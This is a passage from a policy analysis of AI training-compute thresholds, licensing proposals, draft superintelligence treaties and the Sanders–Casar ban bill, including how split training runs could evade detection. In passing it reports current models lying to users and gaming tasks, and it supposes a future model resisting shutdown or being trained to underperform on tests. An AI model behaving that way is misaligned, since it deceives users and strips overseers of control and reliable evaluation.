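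*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, recommends a similar approach. It would count all computation that directly contributes to the model's parameters unless a specific exception applies. Lennart Heim, one of the experts, had advised regulators a year earlier to count only pre-training. The study acknowledges that its advice would probably have been different a year before, and cites the arrival of reasoning models as an example of how quickly the field changes.

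Cumulative counting is harder when several companies work on a model in turn. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. Most companies that fine-tune a model for their own use stay below this limit. But if four companies in turn each add 30%, and the authority compares each addition only with the model that company received, the total nearly triples without any of them becoming a provider. To prevent this, the authority has to keep a running total from the first model onward.

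Distillation raises a similar difficulty when the two models have different owners. A company that buys ordinary access to a chatbot may not know how much computation was used to train it. The web also contains a lot of text written by AI systems, and if a rule counted the computation behind that text toward every model trained on it, almost every new model would exceed the threshold. If the rule counted none of it, a small developer could reproduce much of a large model's ability while reporting only its own computation. A workable rule probably has to distinguish deliberately collecting one model's outputs from incidentally training on AI-written text, and the difference will be hard to prove in court.

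Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. This might expose a hidden earlier stage of training, but it would also cast suspicion on developers who simply have better methods. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that the authority could rarely distinguish the two cases from test scores alone. It would also need access to the model.

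### Adding up providers and owners

Someone has to combine cloud providers' records to detect a training run divided among them. Seferis and Fist propose that providers verify who their customers are and report large jobs to a central body, using identifiers instead of names to protect privacy. The reports would use information that providers mostly collect already, such as the number of chips, the job's duration and the amount of data going in and out. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible.

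The argument depends on fewer than ten providers being able to run frontier training. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and providers must report every job above a tenth of that. A customer who wanted to exceed the threshold without any report would need more than ten jobs, and so would have to use at least one provider more than once. A provider that knows its customers should notice the repeat. If the threshold fell to 10^24 FLOP, many smaller providers could host the parts, and the argument would no longer hold.

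Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They consider the system effective if it forces a violator to take three years or more, because other developers will have more capable models by then. That standard is reasonable for a license, but a ban that halts frontier training everywhere would also stop lawful developers from advancing, so a model that took three years to train could still be the most capable in the world.

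The scheme also covers only rented chips, and most of it would need new rules. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks was not progressing fast enough. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities demand cloud providers' data. A violator could use providers in countries that do not share records with each other.

To address training runs divided among owners, a law can treat companies under common control as one. This affects penalties as well as thresholds. PPC Land gives the maximum fine for a provider under the AI Act as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million. A new company with no turnover would risk at most €15 million, while a group with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion if the authority held the whole group responsible. The American rule on renting chips already combines data centers that share work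 and covers access through intermediaries.

A rule on affiliates would not cover Covenant-72B's participants, who had no common owner. The authority would have to add up all the computation used to train a model and hold each participant responsible for knowingly contributing to an unlicensed run, much as the law punishes bank customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules. Intent to evade the threshold is hard to prove, however, because companies have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as price or a shortage of chips. A rule that counts all parts of a run together, regardless of motive, would be easier to enforce.

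### What a lower threshold costs

If the authority cannot tell which parts of a run belong together, it can lower the threshold for registration or inspection until each part is covered on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly complete a large run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty may need to cover even fairly small data centers, because a government determined to break it would probably divide its training.

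The table shows how many sites a violator would need to match an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP within 100 days, at the useful speed assumed earlier. The last column is very rough because it extends Epoch AI's estimate of lost efficiency to these numbers of sites.

| H100s at each site | Sites needed with no lost efficiency | Sites needed with lost efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 65 |
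| 100 | 289 | about 1,100 |

If every cluster above 1,000 chips must be registered, a violator avoiding registration needs about 65 sites instead of 4. Each site needs a building, a power supply and staff. If each site independently has a 1% chance of being found, the chance that the authority finds at least one rises from 4% to 48%. Smaller sites are harder to find, so the actual increase would be smaller. Investigators who found one site would also have to trace its connections to the others before they could prove the violation.

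The same approach works much less well for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because four sites of 100 chips each would be enough to exceed it. A register that included clusters this small would cover far more lawful owners. By the estimates cited earlier, as many as 30,000 data centers worldwide are above 0.1 megawatts, about the power that 100 chips need. The screening in the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of lawful sites, so it would produce 1,500 false alarms from 30,000 of them. Four unlawful sites would add three or four true alarms, so only about one alarm in 400 would be true.

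Such a register would also cover universities, hospitals and small cloud companies, which high thresholds were meant to exempt. Baker and colleagues leave smaller users out of their verification proposals to avoid intruding on them, but still want governments to check for large collections of chips scattered among many sites. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the authorities can thoroughly assess only a limited number of models and the present threshold includes older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

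An authority could reduce the burden on owners of small clusters by requiring them only to register each cluster's location, chips and main customers, while owners of large clusters would need a license and inspections. The authority could then look for registered small clusters that share customers or have unusual traffic between them, and visit only those. It would still miss clusters whose owners did not register them.

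A divided run needs at least as many chips as an undivided one, and usually more. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect controls on chip exports to remain useful, and Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centers. An authority that knows who bought 10,000 chips can ask where they are, even if the owner has spread them over a hundred buildings.

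## Proposals that license some training runs and ban others

The main laws that use compute thresholds, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, use them to decide which developers must notify an authority, publish a safety plan or undergo an audit, but do not require anyone to get permission to train a model. Several proposals go further. In 2023 a group of researchers argued for licenses, in 2025 others drafted treaties that would ban the largest runs, and in September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that combines a pause, a licensing system and a permanent ban.

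### Laws that require notice but not permission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The Commission can later have a dangerous model taken off the European market, but developers do not need its permission to start a training run.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These larger companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois also has a threshold law,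 and none of the three laws requires a license.

Federal policy is weaker. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, which has not left committee, would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to start the tests, which would look for "scheming behavior" and loss of human control, among other things. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. At the minimum rate, a company that ignored the law for 100 days would owe $100 million, a small part of the billions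 that a leading model costs.

All of these rules depend on self-reporting by developers. This is less of a weakness than it was for whaling quotas, because a company that hides a run from a notification law avoids only the reports and safety work. Licensing would give companies a stronger motive to hide runs, since a company denied a license could do the run only in secret.

The state and European laws also apply to some foreign developers. The AI Act, for example, covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. But a foreign government that trains a model for its own use has no obligations to the Commission.

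### The 2023 case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues argue that ordinary enforcement may come too late for the most dangerous models, since an authority can fine a company only after it has broken a safety standard. Licensing lets the authority check that a company meets the standard beforehand. The simplest version would require a license to deploy a model, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it.

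They give several reasons why a deployment license might not be enough. Thieves could steal a model before its release, or an employee could leak it. Companies also use new models internally and let outside workers test them, so a model can have large effects before its release. Some models may never be released, because their owners would rather use them to develop other products.

A development license could require a company to protect its models from theft, record safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues point to two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them. Laboratories that possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, have their staff screened, and accept inspections.

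Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the riskiest activities, and only where milder rules seemed inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time might be excessive, and they warned that hurried rules could become outdated and hard to change. They also said nobody had a complete set of tests for dangerous abilities. Without such tests, an authority would have little basis for deciding whom to license.

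The regulator that Anderljung and colleagues propose could demand information, visit sites and order audits, so it might catch a license holder that trained without proper security or skipped a risk assessment. These powers would be much less useful against a company that never applied for a license. They wrote mainly with the United States in mind, and an American license would not bind a developer abroad.

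A common objection is that the regulator may not have enough qualified staff. Reviewers would have to judge models that do not exist yet, and most people with the necessary skills work for the applicants at much higher salaries. If each application occupied ten reviewers for three months, an agency with 30 reviewers could decide 12 applications a year. If more arrived, it would have to approve some without a proper review or make lawful developers wait. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would make the queue longer.

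Another objection is regulatory capture, which happens when an agency starts to serve the companies it regulates. Some critics became suspicious when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, because licenses can protect established companies from competitors. If a license costs $20 million in staff and paperwork, it adds 0.4% to the cost of a $5 billion project but 20% to that of a $100 million one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, which would make entry easier. But the agency would still depend on a few companies for its information and probably for many of its recruits. This dependence on the companies it inspects is the sixth condition for unenforceable permits.

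A ban leaves officials less to decide than licensing does, so it needs fewer experts and gives companies less to lobby for. These advantages shrink if the ban has exceptions, because someone must decide who gets them.

### A treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, and Barnett is one of them. They define superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at all intellectual tasks. They think it could cause human extinction if developers build it before knowing how to control it, and that a halt might have to last for decades.

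They reject licensing because they believe nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make such a system safe. If they are right, an authority cannot write license conditions that would make a dangerous run acceptable. As evidence, they point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie to users or find ways to score well on a task without doing it.

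Those failures show that developers have imperfect control over current models, but they are weaker evidence that later models would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A government that thinks the risk is much lower, or expects testing to reveal the danger in time, has good reason to prefer licenses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

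The draft sets several limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They note that some models close to the leading ones are only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have needed approval.

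As training methods improve, developers could train more capable models within the limit every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a developer could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP about 15 months after the original run. If it falls to a tenth, this would take about seven months. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, though inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than chips.

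The monitored range gives the authority some warning. A company that meant to exceed 10^24 FLOP would already need approval at 10^22, and would have to split the run into more than 100 parts to keep each part below that threshold.

The lower limit for existing models closes a gap, because developers have already published models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and anyone with a copy can improve it. Without a separate limit, a company could lawfully add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1. That would be only a quarter of the computation already used to train the model, but it might make the model much more capable.

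Sixteen H100s, the limit for an unmonitored cluster, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. The owner of a single unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule quickly but would need years to complete a banned run. The limit also makes a violation easier to prove, because inspectors only have to count the chips. The 1946 atomic plan would similarly have made a national uranium mine a violation in itself.

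### What the draft treaty could detect

Scher and colleagues would move existing chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The inspectors would begin by determining whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Chip factories would have to stop production if nobody could track their output. These rules would make it hard to train models in a declared data center or to divert new chips.

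Small hidden clusters would be the main weakness. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 13 American homes, far too little for satellites to detect. A violator could also divide a run among clusters that each stay within the 16-chip limit and so are legal to own. By the calculation used earlier for divided runs, about 37 such clusters could match an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The chips would cost less than $20 million.

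Almost any government and many companies could carry out a project of that size. The draft would probably still prevent runs like today's largest, which take tens of thousands of chips. It is much less certain that the draft could stop someone determined to exceed its limit slightly.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China joined but nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China that covers nearly every country.

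Members would get security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would "disrupt" dangerous development, which presumably could mean sabotage or military force. Export controls would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips, currently nearly all of them. A threat of force would be much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

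An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. This suits the two countries that matter most, but either one would sit on the council that heard a serious accusation against it. Each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other, so neither would have to trust the council's findings.

The authors acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could reveal secrets. Investors and companies would lose money, and some governments might abuse their new powers. The authors also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

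### Drafts with higher limits

Two other drafts from 2025, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would require a license for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more and ban runs of 10^27 or more. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs of 10^25 or more. This table shows some of the measures Koopmanschap and Barten list for each draft.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
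|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or license from | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^25 | None |
| Ban from | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Satellite or aerial search | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Export controls on AI chips | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A ban on training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more would not cover any model whose training compute is publicly known. That limit is about twice the compute xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, so at that time the drafts by Miotti and Aguirre were mainly licensing systems. The ban may matter more now, because if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they passed 10^27 FLOP within about five months of Grok 4.

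Under these drafts, an authority could probably enforce the ban more easily than the license requirement, because a run of 10^27 FLOP needs a very large site, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous models between the two thresholds are, and licensing relies on inspectors being able to judge that danger.

Aguirre's draft relies on features of the chips and on mathematical proofs of what a developer has trained. It includes approval before training, limits on connections between chips, and switches that turn chips off remotely. If the technology worked, a company that trained too much on declared chips would have trouble hiding it. But the draft contains none of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding undeclared sites. Miotti and colleagues would use satellites and aircraft to search for sites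 and would also monitor electricity use, which should be enough to find the very large sites that a 10^27 run needs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict the supply of chips by limiting production and controlling exports of chips and the machines that make them. New chips would need a digital license to keep working, so a stolen chip would eventually stop. This proposal also includes no search for hidden sites. The millions of chips already in use would not need a license unless their owners added the requirement, so a violator could hide older chips before the treaty began and use them for a banned run.

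Export controls are the only measure in the table aimed at countries outside an agreement. Miotti and Aguirre do not include them, so their drafts would need nearly every capable country to join. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals generally focus more on declared data centers than on hidden ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the bill later that month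 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

The bill would first pause advanced AI development, reportedly for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no threshold. If the reported threshold is correct, an American company could not begin a training run that would require only a notice in Europe.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A licensing system would then replace the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could inspect powerful models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide's *A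 new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", however little computation a developer used. These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar also mentions the ability to develop new AI in place of human researchers.

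People who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside a company. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

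These penalties avoid some of the weaknesses of fines. Suppose a hidden run is worth $10 billion to a company, and being caught would cost it that gain plus its existing business, worth $100 billion. By the formula for violators who lose their gain, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter the company. The threat is weaker for a start-up with no existing business, although its managers could still go to prison. The penalties also cover attempts to "circumvent" the rules, a term that could apply to dividing a run to stay below the threshold. A recklessness test would help prosecutors here, because they would not have to prove intent to evade the law.

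Courts may hesitate to impose such penalties when the offence is unclear, and the ban on superintelligence is hard to define. In Sanders and Casar's early summary, the ban covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23 they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds human abilities across "most domains", according to a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill also covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity.

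Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have argued that some existing models were illegal. The later wording makes that argument harder, but it still leaves open which domains count, how a court should compare a model with a human, and which human to use. A model might be better than most people at law and mathematics but worse than the best specialists. The precursor rule has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to users, so the rule could ban many chatbots if "deceive humans" covers that behavior. The department might settle these questions with standard tests, but a developer could then train a model to do badly on them.

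Inspectors would also catch violations of the bill's two parts at different times. During the pause, they could detect an unlawful run while it was under way by looking for a large amount of training. They could confirm that a model was superintelligent only after it existed, when staff might already have copied it or the model might be able to resist being shut down. Requiring a plan before development would give the department an earlier chance to object, but it would help only with companies that submit honest plans.

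According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor advanced systems throughout their development. The summary mentions no register of chips or search for undeclared data centers, so the bill would work best against large American companies, whose data centers are well known. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Until other countries agreed, the rest of the bill would not affect training there.

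### Freezing data centers instead of training

Sanders had earlier taken a different approach. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would forbid upgrades to existing AI data centers and stop construction of new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, and his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a pause in AI development.

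Construction is much easier to monitor than computation. A large data center needs permits, an electricity connection and months of building work, all of which are visible to neighbors or satellites. Like the ban on Sunday liquor sales that Glaeser and Shleifer discuss, the rule would let an outsider recognize most violations without entering the building. Upgrades would be harder to detect, because an owner can replace chips inside the building.

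But the bill would still allow training in existing data centers. If Amazon's site at New Carlisle used all its capacity for training, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three weeks and reach 10^25 FLOP in ten hours. The moratorium would slow the growth of training runs only as companies ran short of chips, and they could then move chips from serving customers to training. The moratorium would also block new data centers that would only have run existing models.

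To discourage companies from building abroad instead, the bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws against AI's dangers. These restrictions would cover most of the world, including close allies, and would require the kind of export enforcement that has failed to keep chips out of China.

The moratorium addresses some complaints that a ban on large training runs would not. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A limit on training FLOP does little for a voter who objects to a data center's noise or electricity use. But the moratorium restricts the wrong thing for someone who mainly fears a dangerous model, because the largest existing sites are already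 big enough to train one.

### The dispute in Congress

The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not gamble on it. Sanders argues that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be allowed to build more advanced systems. Casar adds that no other industry gets to decide for itself how much risk the public should accept.

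Foreign competition is one of the main arguments against the bill. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins overall, and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that Trump could do the same with China.

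If the United States is only about six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a longer pause could end its lead. The Department of Homeland Security took more than three months to open after Congress created it in November 2002, even though it mostly combined existing agencies. A new AI department would have to hire experts and then write its rules, which would probably take more than a year. Reagan's example also involved a treaty that both sides signed before destroying missiles, so it supports negotiating more than it supports pausing first.

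Opponents also object that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Casar says the bill would not stop all AI and that he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. People could keep using most existing chatbots, but more capable models would arrive later, and nobody can predict which discoveries that would delay. The permanent ban could give up more benefits, because a system better than humans in most fields might also be the most useful one for medicine. Supporters would accept that loss if they think such a system might kill everyone.

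Some people who share the sponsors' fears want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to make an enforceable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Two House members, one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders announced his bill. Their bill would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

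Politics has also made the term "superintelligence" less clear. Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence should be called "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If officials use the term for all AI, voters may misunderstand what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit, although a court would follow the definition in the law.

The Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass the bill even before the midterm elections in November 2026, and Tom's Guide reports that the bill remains in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the newly elected members take office in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
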